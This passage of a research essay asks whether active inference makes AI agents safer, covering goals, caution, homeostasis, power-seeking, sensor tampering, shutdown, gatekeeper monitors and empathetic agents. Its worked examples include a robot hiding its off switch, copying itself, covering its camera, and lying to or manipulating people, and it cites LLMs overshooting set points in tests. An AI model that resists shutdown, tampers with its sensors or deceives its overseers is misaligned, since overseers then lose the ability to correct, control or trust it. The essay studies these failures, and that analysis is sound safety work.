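Biehl and colleagues also found that papers on the principle define a Markov blanket in different ways. One definition is that internal and external states do not influence each other directly. Another is that they are statistically independent once the state of the blanket is known. Neither definition implies the other. Some papers also restrict how the parts of the system can influence one another, but combining this restriction with the first definition prevents the sensory states from directly influencing the internal ones, which makes it doubtful whether they should be called sensory.

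The critique concerns only the claim that agents that minimise free energy emerge wherever something persists, so it does not affect agents designed to minimise free energy. Biehl and colleagues leave open whether the derivation could be repaired. Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, which attributes the problems to an early formulation and distinguishes exact from approximate inference.

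Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined simple linear systems. As Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese describe the result, the assumptions behind the principle hold only for systems that interact symmetrically with their surroundings. Living things interact asymmetrically, because they seek out some exchanges, such as eating, and avoid others. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that the critique exposed an ambiguity in the equations for how a system's most probable state moves. They say that the critique misinterprets how surprise and free energy relate, but that the discussion it started has helped researchers better understand the principle's scope.

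Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a more philosophical objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a feature of a model that modellers use to identify which variables they can ignore when they study another one. Friston's followers often treat it as a physical boundary between an agent and the world. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that finding a blanket in a model does not prove that a boundary exists in nature, let alone that the system inside it makes inferences. Gomez-Marin puts this as "Life can't live in a map" in *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, a commentary on their paper.

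Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that the principle does not confuse the map with the territory. They present it as a scientist's model of systems that can themselves be described as modelling their surroundings. This position is coherent, but it weakens the claim that the principle explains an agent's goals, because the preferences then belong to the scientist's description. Such a description can be useful without explaining why the system behaves as it does.

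### Does the principle add anything?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, grants that the principle is true but questions whether it is useful. He calls it an unfalsifiable tautology, like any proven theorem, so anything that follows from it also follows directly from its premises. Some theorems are still worth knowing because they keep coming up in practical problems. Byrnes says that every specific claim he has seen about how the brain works was easier to discuss without the principle.

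One of Byrnes's examples is a thermostat that turns on a heater. In the language of active inference, the thermostat "predicts" that the room will stay at a constant temperature, and the heater makes the prediction true. Byrnes asks what would happen if the thermostat's spring were sticky, or if the heater needed signals from two thermostats before it came on. These questions are easy to answer if you think of the thermostat as a feedback device, but he doubts that anyone would work out the answers from its supposed predictions.

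Byrnes also compares the thermostat with a supercomputer that forecasts the weather. Only the supercomputer produces a signal that it has optimised to match a later one. Using "prediction" for both makes it harder to see what is special about a system that can forecast and plan. In a section added in December 2024, he writes that people can want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it, which seems to him incompatible with the foundations of active inference.

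In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Roman Leventov (2023) argues that a general framework is valuable because nobody knows what design the first highly capable AI systems will have. The same vocabulary could describe an agent trained by rewards, a language model or a swarm. He also says that describing a lizard as a reinforcement learner is no more natural than describing it as an active inference agent, and that scientists should use whichever model predicts its behaviour better.

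Leventov largely concedes that the free energy principle does not explain an agent's goals. He finds the usual step from the principle to active inference unconvincing. The newer version of the principle, which follows whole paths over time and does not need a steady state, gives a system beliefs about the present but not about the future. Leventov prefers to treat active inference as a theory that the principle inspired but does not imply. On this view, the principle is "not tasked to explain" where preferences come from, and an agent's preferences are a starting assumption.

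A commenter on Byrnes's post offers a better defence of the principle, as an attempt to define what an agent is. Observers who explain behaviour by a reward function cannot always tell whether the agent has unusual rewards or unusual beliefs, and the complete class theorem exposes the same ambiguity. The commenter would instead define a type of agent by the statistics of what crosses its boundary, and describe its behaviour as staying close to that definition. Byrnes answers that if he understood a robot's algorithm well enough, he could predict everything it would do without first deciding whether it was an agent. Even if the definition succeeded, it would classify the robot by the goals its behaviour displays without explaining how the robot came to have them.

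### When a system can be said to have a goal

Other researchers start from the dynamics of a particular system and ask whether interpreting it as having beliefs or goals is justified. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor give a test for beliefs. An interpretation assigns a belief to each internal state of the system. It is acceptable only if, for every possible input, each change of state updates the belief as Bayes' rule requires.

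A simple counter that goes up by one when a coin lands heads and down by one when it lands tails can pass this test. An observer could interpret it as tracking which of two coins someone is tossing, one that lands heads two times in three or one that does so one time in three. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin, so if a count of zero stands for a probability of 1/2 that it is the first coin, a count of one stands for 2/3 and a count of two for 4/5. The counter always moves to the correct probability. If it jumped back to zero whenever it should have reached three, the interpretation would fail, because a head would sometimes lower the probability of the first coin.

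Biehl and Virgo extended the test to goals in 2022, in *Interpreting Systems as Solving POMDPs*. POMDPs are partially observable Markov decision processes, which most active inference agents use. The system must pass the test for beliefs and also take actions that are optimal for the proposed goal, given those beliefs. If the counter controls a machine that always bets on the more likely side, an observer can say that its goal is to win. If someone reverses the wires so that it always bets on the less likely side, the beliefs stay the same but the goal is now to lose.

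This approach does not assume that everything that persists has beliefs. A rock passes the test only trivially, for instance under a model in which nothing that happens to it carries information. But more than one interpretation can pass. The same counter also fits a model with two possible coins, one that lands heads three times in four and one that lands heads one time in four, where each head triples the odds on the first coin. The test can show which goals fit a system's behaviour, but not why the system has them. The betting machine has its goals because of how someone wired it.

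### Machines that other people keep running

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese ask what it would take for an artificial agent to be the source of its own goals. They are sympathetic to the free energy principle but do not think satisfying it is enough. Two pendulums that swing in time with each other satisfy it, since an observer can describe each one as inferring the other's state. They call this "mere" active inference and contrast it with "adaptive" active inference, in which a system selects actions to change its relation to its surroundings.

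Even adaptive active inference needs something to be at stake for the agent. A bacterium must keep rebuilding itself or die, and Kiverstein and colleagues argue that this is why food is good for it and poison is bad. They acknowledge that engineers have struggled to build machines that physically sustain themselves. As an alternative, they suggest robots with self-sustaining habits of perceiving and acting, which might give the robots goals of their own. They say researchers have yet to build the formal models this would need.

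Today's AI agents do not keep themselves in existence in this way. An assistant persists because its owner pays for electricity, replaces broken hardware and keeps copies of its files. The owner can do this whether the assistant prefers honest answers or flattering ones, so the free energy principle gives no reason to expect one preference over the other. Customers' choices about which assistants to keep using might act like natural selection, but they would favour whatever keeps customers, which could well be flattery.

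The argument from persistence is stronger for a machine that has to look after itself, such as a robot that must find its own charging point. If such a robot is still running after a year, we can infer that it tends to recharge. To learn whether it also delivers parcels or guards a warehouse, we would have to watch it, inspect its preferences or ask whoever wrote them.

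## Would an active inference agent be cautious, satisfiable and easy to correct?

An agent with a sensible goal can still act recklessly, carry on after it has succeeded, or resist people who try to stop it. Proponents of active inference say it makes such behaviour less likely. Their case is mostly theoretical, so the best way to check it is often to work through the formula for expected free energy, G. Most examples here use a simple robot that cleans a room.

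### Caution

The argument for caution relies on both terms of G, risk and ambiguity. The risk term steers the agent away from outcomes with a low preferred probability. A 10 per cent chance of an outcome that the designer gave a preferred probability of 1 in 1,000 adds 0.46 to a policy's score. Da Costa and colleagues expect an agent in an unfamiliar environment to concentrate on reducing ambiguity at first, because it can judge risk accurately only once it understands its situation. For example, an assistant might ask clarifying questions before starting a task. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't support it with an experiment.

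This caution covers only harms that the designer has marked as improbable enough, as with the assistant that can guess, ask or wait. The agent's model also has to represent the harm. If the cleaning robot's model includes clean and dirty floors but no vase, knocking over the vase has no effect on G.

Adding the vase to the model is not enough to protect it. In a sketch of a robot that prevents harm to people, Da Costa and colleagues suggest starting with a flat preference over everything else, which gives each state the same probability. They expect this to leave the robot's behaviour largely unchanged. But an agent that tries to match a flat distribution favours policies that make every state equally likely. If "intact" and "broken" each have a preferred probability of 50 per cent, leaving the vase alone has a risk of 0.693, while a shortcut that breaks it half the time has a risk of zero,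 so the robot takes the shortcut if nothing else separates the two policies.

Curiosity can also make an agent less cautious. Suppose the robot finds a button that is equally likely to ring a chime or set off the sprinklers, and pressing it will reveal which. The designer has given quiet a preferred probability of 0.40, the chime 0.40 and the sprinklers 0.20. Pressing the button scores 0.570 and leaving it alone scores 0.916, so the robot presses it because it chooses the lower score. The chime is no better than quiet and the sprinklers are worse, but learning what the button does lowers the score for pressing it by 0.693. With quiet and the chime equally preferred, the robot leaves the button alone only if the sprinklers' preferred probability is less than a quarter of that for quiet.

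*Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) suggests a different score for settings where exploration is dangerous, the free energy of the future, which penalises information gain. Pressing the button then scores 1.263, worse than leaving it alone. But the same change removes the assistant's reason to ask a question instead of waiting. Either score distinguishes a harmless question from a dangerous experiment only if the agent's preferences do.

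### Goals that can be satisfied

A human body keeps its temperature near 37 degrees, and being too hot is as dangerous as being too cold. This kind of regulation is called homeostasis, and the target value is a set point. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that AI agents should have several goals of this kind. An agent with a set point of 100 paperclips would make about 100 and then rest, while one that maximised paperclips would never finish. Pihlakas proposes a reward of this form:

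reward = − Σ wᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

Each goal i has a target and a weight wᵢ for its importance. Squaring the differences penalizes one large miss more than several small ones. With equal weights, missing one target by 4 gives a penalty of 16, while missing four targets by 1 each gives a total of 4. The agent therefore tends to work on whichever goal is furthest from its target.

An active inference designer can produce the same penalty with a bell-shaped preference distribution, because the logarithm of a bell curve falls with the square of the distance from its centre. If the curve has a standard deviation of σ, the penalty's weight is 1/(2σ²). A set point is therefore easy to write in either framework, but neither guarantees one. If a designer gives the highest preferred probability to the largest possible number of paperclips, for example, the agent cannot satisfy its goal early.

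Uncertainty makes it harder for an agent to stop. Suppose the robot has made its 100 paperclips, and the designer has given "exactly 100 in the bin tomorrow" a preferred probability of 99.99 per cent. Someone might take a paperclip overnight, so the robot considers protecting them:

| What the robot does next | Chance of exactly 100 tomorrow | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 99% | 0.0362 |
| Locks the door | 99.9% | 0.0014 |
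| Builds a vault | 99.99% | 0 |
| Builds a fortress | 99.9999% | 0.0001 |

The robot builds the vault, while a reward maximiser with the same log preferences would build the fortress. Matching a distribution therefore does give the agent a stopping point, but where it stops depends on the preferred probability the designer sets. At 99 per cent, the robot would have stopped at once. A designer who just wants 100 paperclips might set a probability so close to 1 that the robot would have to build the fortress to match it.

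A mild preference for resting would help. If the designer makes an idle hour 1 per cent more probable than a working one, each hour of work adds about 0.01 to the score. An hour spent locking the door is still worthwhile, because it lowers the risk by 0.035, but building a vault as well is not, because that would lower the risk by only another 0.001.

A commenter on Pihlakas's post suggests that an agent could get around a preference for resting by renting a server and running a copy of itself with the "laziness" removed. The original would rest while the copy worked nonstop to make the paperclips more secure. Pihlakas replies that creating such a copy takes effort, that the original agent is responsible for what the copy does, and that an agent with several goals would notice the damage to the others. For an active inference agent, this reply works only if the agent's model connects the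 copy's actions to outcomes in the preference distribution. If the preference for resting covers only the robot's own motors, the copy's work doesn't conflict with it.

Pihlakas accepts that homeostasis is necessary but not sufficient for alignment, and warns that a safety goal can itself become endless if an agent devotes all its resources to verifying that it is completely safe. To prevent this, Pihlakas proposes making each further check worth less than the last.

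The most relevant experiments tested language models, not active inference agents. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two models from 2024, simple text-based control tasks. In one task, the model had to keep two independent variables near a set point of 100 while random changes pushed them up and down. At each step it chose how much to add to each variable, and it earned one point for every unit it added. But if a variable was more than 10 away from its set point, the model lost ten points for each unit of that distance. Each model attempted the task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt.

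Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one variable to control. With two, they often began well and then pushed one variable far beyond its set point. In one run, GPT-4o mini added larger and larger amounts until the variable was almost 11,000 too high. Near the end it added 320 units in a single step, which earned 320 points and a penalty of more than 100,000. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that the models usually did not recover after such a change. They suggest several possible causes, including a tendency to copy recent actions, but have not established which is right.

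The researchers identified the failures by reading the logs and did not report how often each kind occurred, so the study does not show how common they are. It does show that telling a model about a set point and the penalty for missing it may not be enough. An agent that calculated G correctly would not make this mistake. But *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes an agent whose preferences are sentences that a language model interprets, and that agent might make the same mistake.

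*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) provides eight grid environments that illustrate related problems, such as maximising a bounded goal or depleting a shared resource. Researchers could use them to test active inference agents.

### Power and curiosity

Some intermediate aims, such as gaining money or computing power and staying in operation, tend to be useful to a capable enough agent across a wide range of final goals. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, and it worries them because an agent could seek power even though nobody gave it power as a goal. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) summarises the standard account of instrumental convergence, which draws on work by Omohundro, Bostrom, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

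Roman Leventov, who defended the free energy principle against Byrnes, argues that active inference is a formal description of this tendency. His argument has four steps:

1. An active inference agent chooses the plan with the lowest G, added up over some future period.
2. The theory does not specify the period. Intuitively it should be the agent's whole lifetime, which for an AI agent may have no end.
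3. Over an endless period the total is infinite, but the agent can still make progress by learning to plan further ahead and carry out its plans better.
4. Minimising expected free energy is therefore equivalent to instrumental convergence.

An active inference agent chooses the plan with the lowest G, but it doesn't have to plan over its whole lifetime. The designer sets the horizon, which strongly affects how much the agent gains from extra resources. Suppose a spare battery would lower the cleaning robot's G by 0.03 a day, from 0.05 to 0.02, and fetching it would add 0.6 once. The reduction would take 20 days to offset the 0.6, so the robot will fetch the battery only if it plans more than 20 days ahead.

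The total is also not always infinite. If an agent expects its outcomes to match its preferences exactly and its observations to be unambiguous, every future step scores zero, so the total is zero. Such an agent has no reason to seek more power unless something threatens its preferred outcomes. Most real agents will fall short of a perfect match, but how far short depends on the preferences their designers specified.

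An agent can improve its own planning only if it models its abilities and the actions that change them, such as buying computing time. The cleaning robot's model includes no such actions. A much more capable agent that learned its own model might well discover some, and Leventov is mainly concerned about such agents.

The argument shows that active inference does not prevent a capable agent that plans far ahead from seeking power. Equating active inference with power-seeking overstates the result, which depends on the agent's planning horizon, preferences and model. A reward maximiser with a long horizon would have much the same incentive to seek power.

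Active inference adds its own incentive to seek information. Whenever an agent still has something to learn, G rewards it for gaining information, even if the information does not help with its goal. Better sensors, more data and greater freedom of movement all make learning easier. Some versions also favour plans that keep many future states open, which an agent cannot do once someone has switched it off. The incentive to learn weakens as the agent learns, but in a changing world there may always be more to find out.

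Leventov adds that an advanced agent might read about active inference, come to believe that it is a free energy minimiser, and put this identity ahead of the goals its designers gave it. But the standard agent's beliefs about itself do not alter its preferences. The danger would arise in an agent that could learn or rewrite its preferences.

Wen proposes active inference as a route to safer AI, but also expects instrumental convergence, including managing resources, forming coalitions and self-preservation. Wen hopes to limit these behaviours by requiring agents to state their intermediate goals in plain language and by keeping records that people can audit. Wen also thinks researchers should watch for "survival strategies developed by obsolete agents facing phase-out".

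### Tampering with sensors

An agent can sometimes get the observations it prefers without changing the world. Suppose the cleaning robot checks the room with a camera, and the designer gives a clean image a preferred probability of 0.95 and a dirty image 0.05. Cleaning works 80 per cent of the time. The robot could instead cover the camera with a picture of a clean room, which always produces a clean image. The designer could also apply the same probabilities to the room itself:

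| Policy | G with preferences over images | G with preferences over the room |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Cover the camera | 0.051 | 2.996 |

If its preferences are over images, the robot covers the camera instead of cleaning. Cleaning scores 0.500 for information gain, because the robot does not know in advance whether it will work, but this is not enough to make it the better option. Ambiguity does not count against tampering, because a picture taped over the lens is perfectly predictable. Cleaning would have to work more than about 87 per cent of the time to score better than tampering.

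Sharper preferences make the problem worse. If the preferred probability of a clean image is 0.999, cleaning scores 0.882 and covering the camera scores 0.001. A reinforcement learning agent that gets its reward from the image has the same incentive to cover the camera.

With preferences over the room, the robot cleans, but only if its model represents the room and the image separately and predicts that covering the camera changes only the image. A robot that has always seen the two agree might take the picture as proof that the room is clean. Covering the camera would then score 0.051 again.

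Proponents differ on whether to define risk over states of the external world, as Da Costa and colleagues do, or over observations, as Wen's formula does. Champion and colleagues pointed out that preferences over states are hard to specify when a neural network has learned the states.

Walters and colleagues suggest hiding the real preference distribution from the agent in a separate program, called a gatekeeper, which would use it to judge the agent's plans. This could make it harder for the agent to learn how to exploit the preferences. But if the gatekeeper relied on the same camera as the agent, covering the lens would make its judgments wrong too.

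Leventov raises the possibility of an agent that perceives the world only through conversations with people. People would then be its sensors, and an agent that preferred good reports could try to deceive them. None of the works discussed here tests an active inference agent that can tamper with its sensors.

### Correction and shutdown

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Wen claims that the drive to minimise surprise promotes corrigibility. This is plausible when the correction concerns a belief. For example, if an assistant guesses wrong about what the user meant and the user says so, it updates its belief.

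The standard active inference agent does not treat an instruction to change its goals as evidence that its preferences are wrong. An unexpected correction also creates surprise, which the agent can reduce either by learning to expect corrections or by preventing them. The aim of minimising surprise does not determine which it will do.

An engineered agent will not necessarily resist being switched off, even though the free energy principle emphasizes self-maintenance. It has a reason to stay on only if it prefers to stay on or needs to be running to get what it prefers. The second condition holds for most useful tasks.

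Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot tries to make it accept shutdown by setting these preferences:

- The robot runs and nobody presses the off switch: 0.90.
- Someone presses the switch and the robot shuts down: 0.09.
- Someone presses the switch and the robot keeps running: 0.01.

Once someone has pressed the switch, shutting down scores 2.408 and carrying on scores 4.605, so the robot shuts down. But it could also hide the switch in advance, which guarantees that it runs and nobody presses it. Its choice depends on how likely it thinks a press is:

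| Chance that someone will press the switch | G if the robot leaves the switch alone | G if it hides the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| 20% | 0.065 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.564 | 0.105 |

The robot leaves the switch alone as long as the chance that someone will press it is below about 24 per cent. A reward maximiser with the same log preferences would hide the switch however small the chance was, so matching offers some protection. But it fails when people are likely to want to turn the robot off, which is when they most need the switch.

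The designer can fix this problem by adding "the robot runs with a hidden switch" as an outcome and giving it a preferred probability of 0.005, taken from the 0.01 for ignoring a press. Hiding the switch then scores 5.298, which is worse than certain shutdown. But the designer has to think of every form of resistance. The robot might instead copy itself or talk people out of pressing the switch.

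Da Costa and colleagues do not expect the agent they propose to always obey. A robot whose only goal was to prevent harm to people might learn to protect itself, because it could not help anyone if it no longer existed. It might also override explicit orders if it judged that people would be better off. They suggest limiting what such agents can do until the agents understand people well enough.

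Pihlakas expects homeostatic agents to be easier to interrupt. They would assume that their set points might change and so would not plan indefinitely far ahead. Once they had reached their set points, they would have little reason to stop anyone from setting new ones. But an agent that is still working towards a set point, or that foresees a change, may have a reason to resist. If a heating system is set to 20 degrees and predicts that someone will change its set point to 25, it will evaluate the warmer room against its current set point and treat it as a failure. Pihlakas acknowledges that researchers still need to develop and test ways to stop agents from resisting or reversing such changes.

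### An experiment with gatekeepers

Walters and colleagues tested a form of outside intervention in a driving simulator. Each simulation put 24 vehicles on a highway, twelve of them as background traffic. The other twelve could drive defensively or aggressively, and the aggressive style allowed tailgating and risky lane changes. Depending on the version, gatekeepers controlled four or all twelve of these vehicles, which started out aggressive.

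Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible ten-step futures. It gave each future a loss based on the vehicle's speed, any collisions, and how closely and how fast it approached other vehicles. Each gatekeeper then averaged its risk score with those of its neighbours. If the average rose above 2.2, the gatekeeper switched its vehicle to defensive driving, and switched it back if the average later fell below 1.8. The gap between the thresholds prevented constant switching.

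Walters and colleagues ran each version 1,200 times for up to 80 steps and compared the results with runs in which all twelve vehicles drove aggressively or all drove defensively. With four gatekeepers, there were slightly fewer crashes than in the aggressive runs. With twelve, crashes were about as rare as in the defensive runs for the first half of the simulation, after which the results diverged. In that first half, the vehicles also drove nearly as fast as the aggressive drivers. Around step 25, their average loss was clearly lower than in either comparison.

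The study shows that a program can make driving safer by simulating the near future and intervening when the risk is high. But it is weak evidence for active inference in particular. The gatekeepers could observe everything in the simulation, and Walters and colleagues assumed that the preferences were correct, so they dropped the uncertainty terms from the formula. They acknowledge that the resulting score is identical to expected utility with a discount for later outcomes. A gatekeeper based on rewards could therefore have used the same score.

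The vehicles also followed fixed driving rules. They could not learn that a gatekeeper was about to intervene or act to avoid it. The gatekeepers only changed how the vehicles drove.

None of the works discussed here tests whether an active inference agent will let people shut it down or rewrite its preferences. Wen proposes measuring how agents respond to human feedback during a task and whether they drift from their original constraints, but has not run the experiments. Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent an off switch that it could hide and varying how likely people are to press the switch.

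## Could an active inference agent learn and serve human preferences?

The cleaning robot broke vases and hid its off switch whenever its designer had failed to foresee something. An agent that learned what people want might need less foresight from its designer. Da Costa and colleagues develop this idea in their 2024 paper on structure learning, which means learning which hidden causes, including other people, produce an agent's data and how those causes affect one another. They argue that if an agent could learn a person's model of the world, it would also learn the person's preferences, because active inference puts both in the same model.

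### Alignment as meeting a person's expectations

For Da Costa and colleagues, an agent is aligned with someone if it behaves as that person's model of the world expects. An assistant that completes tasks as its user intends is unsurprising to the user, and so aligned. They define a person's well-being and harm in the same terms:

well-being(t) = ln P(d) = −harm(t)

Here d is the data the person has at time t, such as what they see and feel, and P(d) is its probability under their own model. Harm is therefore the same as surprise, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. If someone is 95 per cent sure that a robot will bring the tea they ordered, getting the tea causes 0.05 nats of harm and not getting it causes 3.00.

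Something can behave as expected without being useful, like a rock that stays where it is. Da Costa and colleagues therefore want an "empathetic agent", which represents other people's mental states and acts accordingly. It would watch what a person does, estimate what the person can perceive, and look for the model that best explains their actions. This is much easier if the agent can assume the person's model resembles its own.

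Computational psychiatrists already do something similar when they compare models to find the one that best explains a patient's choices. An empathetic agent would have to go further and discover the structure of a model unlike its own. Da Costa and colleagues say that no one has yet developed agents with this ability, so their proposal is conceptual.

### Asimov's First Law as a formula

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Da Costa and colleagues use it as an illustration, not as a practical solution. They take the expected free energy G and drop every outside variable except the person's harm, h:

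G(π) = KL( q(h | π) ‖ C(h) ) + E_q(h | π)[ H( p(o | h) ) ]

Risk is now low when the robot expects the person's harm to follow the preferred distribution C(h). Ambiguity is low when the robot could predict its observations if it knew the person's level of harm.

The designer has to make low harm more probable than high harm in C(h). Da Costa and colleagues suggest a distribution that falls off exponentially. The robot tries to match this distribution, so if C(h) is proportional to e⁻ʰ, risk is lowest when the person's harm varies around an average of 1 nat, rather than when harm is zero. A distribution that falls ten times as fast lowers this average to 0.1 nats.

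Asimov's Second Law requires robots to obey people, and the Third requires them to protect themselves, unless this conflicts with an earlier law. Da Costa and colleagues expect a robot to learn both from the First. Ignoring an order surprises the person who gave it, as in the tea example, so the robot should learn to obey. It should also learn to protect itself, because it has to exist to help.

The robot plans only as far ahead as it thinks the person does, because it relies on the person's model. Da Costa and colleagues note that it might fail to protect someone from an event they could not foresee but would care about when it happened. They expect this problem to ease when a robot serves several people, since it would adopt the longest planning horizon among them, but this would not help someone who lived alone with the robot.

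### Does low surprise mean that a person is doing well?

The definition of harm gives strange results for people who expect bad things, such as the person with chronic back pain from the earlier example. Here are the figures for that person and two others:

| Person | Expected outcome | Harm | Unexpected outcome | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has chronic back pain | A day in pain (82%) | 0.20 | A day without pain (18%) | 1.73 |
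| Has applied for a job with little hope | Rejection (95%) | 0.05 | An offer (5%) | 3.00 |
| Is used to others ignoring their requests | The robot ignores a request (80%) | 0.22 | The robot does as they ask (20%) | 1.61 |

In each case, the outcome the person would prefer counts as the more harmful one. The third case also undermines the route to the Second Law, because a robot would learn to keep ignoring people who were used to being ignored.

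Psychological research suggests that such cases are common. According to *A continuum hypothesis of psychotomimetic rapid antidepressants*, the core symptoms of depression seem to centre on seeing bad events as likely and good ones as unlikely. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* describes low mood as a strategy that reduces the chance of unpredictable dealings with other people, so a depressed person may encounter fewer surprises. Pleasant surprises are a problem too. In a gambling task described in *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*, people's happiness rose when a reward was better than expected and fell when it was worse.

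As in the debate over persistence, one can reply that the expectations that matter are the inherited ones, not a person's forecasts. According to *Consciousness in active inference*, the inherited expectations carry a very high weight. If the inherited part of a person's model gave pain a probability of 5 per cent, a day in pain would cause 3.00 nats of harm and a day without pain 0.05, no matter how often the person was in pain.

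This reply gives the right answer for pain, but it changes the definition so that harm depends on one part of the person's model. The robot then has to identify that part from behaviour that reflects the whole model. People also have no evolved expectations about job offers or train times, and most of what they ask an assistant for involves things like these.

A different reply deals with pleasant surprises. *Losing Ourselves* argues that people also expect their prediction errors to fall at a certain rate, and that how they feel reflects whether the errors fall faster or slower than expected. A job offer could feel good because it settles several worries at once. *Playfulness and the meaningful life* (Kiverstein and Miller, 2023), which Da Costa and colleagues cite in support of their definition, likewise argues that flourishing depends on the errors people expect in the future as well as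 on present ones. It describes a helpless person who comes to expect failure and stays in a dull job or an unhealthy relationship. These accounts are more plausible than the original definition, but they use different quantities from ln P(d), so a designer who accepted them would have to rewrite the First Law formula.

A robot could also reduce someone's surprise by changing what they expect. For example, a woman might have visitors on about half of all days and be unable to predict which. Each day then has a surprise of 0.69, with or without a visitor. If the robot turned visitors away until she was 99 per cent sure of being alone, each day alone would have a surprise of 0.01. Her surprise would not rise during the change, provided the robot judged each day by the expectations she had by then.

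The agent may also be dishonest. A patient who is 99 per cent sure that a scan is clear will suffer 4.6 nats of harm on hearing that it is not, so a robot that plans only a short way ahead has a reason to withhold the result. Da Costa and colleagues accept that a benevolent agent might tell white lies or manipulate people for their own good, just as it might override their orders.

### Inferring what people want and asking them

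Reinforcement learning researchers have worked on the same problem for years. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended this to a shared task in 2016 with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now also called an assistance game. The person and the machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the machine has to learn this as it acts.

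An empathetic agent has to solve this inverse problem too. Da Costa and colleagues say it could do so by assuming that people minimise expected free energy "or any other objective". Their addition is that the agent would learn the structure of the person's beliefs as well as their goals. This matters when those beliefs are wrong. For example, if a user asks for a ticket on a train that no longer runs, a helpful assistant has to recognise that the user wants to reach the destination and is mistaken about the timetable. Earlier Bayesian models also infer beliefs and desires together, but assume the structure of the person's model is already known.

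It is often impossible to tell an agent's beliefs from its goals by behaviour alone, as with the assistant that always checked before deleting a file. An inverse reinforcement learner has the same problem, but it at least treats what a person expects and what they want as different things to estimate. Da Costa and colleagues treat expectations as preferences, which is why the person in pain was counted as better off in pain.

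They also argue that an empathetic agent is naturally curious about people, because it has to resolve ambiguity about them. Their First Law formula does not quite produce this curiosity. Suppose a care robot thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a patient is in pain, and its designer has given pain a preferred probability of 10 per cent. The robot can ask the patient, who answers truthfully. It can watch the patient's face, which misleads it one time in five. Or it can look at a blank wall. None of these options changes whether the patient is in pain, so the risk is the same for all three.

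| Option | Risk | Ambiguity | G | Uncertainty left about the pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the patient | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 | 0 |
| Watch the patient's face | 0.511 | 0.500 | 1.011 | 0.500 |
| Look at the wall | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.693 |

The robot has no reason to prefer asking to looking at the wall. The ambiguity term penalises unreliable evidence but not a lack of evidence, and a blank wall looks the same whatever the patient feels, so looking at it incurs no penalty. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) uses expected free energy to choose a language model's replies to a user. It avoids this problem by penalising the uncertainty in the last column, so a robot with that score would ask.

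A robot with the First Law formula would also ask a question if it planned a second step, in which it used the answer to decide whether to fetch a painkiller. But a reward maximiser that plans two steps ahead would ask too, as would the machine in an assistance game. Asking questions follows more naturally from active inference than from these approaches only if the designer picks a version of the score that rewards information whether or not it is useful.

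Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) make a more modest claim in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*. They expect similar behavior from any agent that models its partner separately from how much it values the partner's outcomes, and they note related results in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In their view, the advantage of active inference is that it measures goals, curiosity and the partner's welfare in the same unit, so the agent can trade them off directly. But they still set by hand how much their agents care about others.

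### Understanding without caring

Theory of mind is the ability to recognise that others have their own beliefs and goals. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) gave this ability to one of two agents on a three-by-three grid. At each step, the agent predicts what the other will do, works out its own best response, and considers what each of them would then see and believe. It plans three steps ahead.

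In the first task, the agents start in opposite corners and have to swap places. The shortest route for both runs through the central square, where they get stuck permanently if they meet. Two ordinary agents collided there. The agent with theory of mind predicted that the other would take the centre and went around it, so both reached their corners. In the second task, both agents knew about one apple and were equally far from it. Two ordinary agents went for the same apple and only one got it, while the agent with theory of mind searched elsewhere and found another.

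Pitliya and colleagues present these as illustrative runs, without averages or statistical tests, and they told the agent the other agent's goals. The agent scored its plans only by its own preferences, and it cooperated only because a collision would have kept it from its own goal. In a task where pushing the other agent aside served those preferences better, the same foresight could have helped it do that.

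Albarracin and colleagues separated prediction from concern in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. Each agent scores its actions with

G = (1 − λ) G(self) + λ G(other)

where λ is the weight it gives to its partner's outcome, from 0 to 1. Some agents also learned to predict their partner from its past moves, and those agents gained a bonus for information about the partner's own λ. The researchers ran each pairing for 100 rounds with 25 random seeds:

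| Pairing | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with λ = 0 that do not learn about their partner | 0% | 100% |
| Two agents with λ = 0 that learn about their partner | 0% | 96% |
| Two agents with λ = 0.6 that learn about their partner | 95% | 0% |

Without concern for the partner, learning about it did not produce cooperation. This supports Da Costa and colleagues' own warning that empathy, by which they mean modelling another mind, does not guarantee benevolence, because a hostile agent can use the same knowledge to deceive or manipulate.

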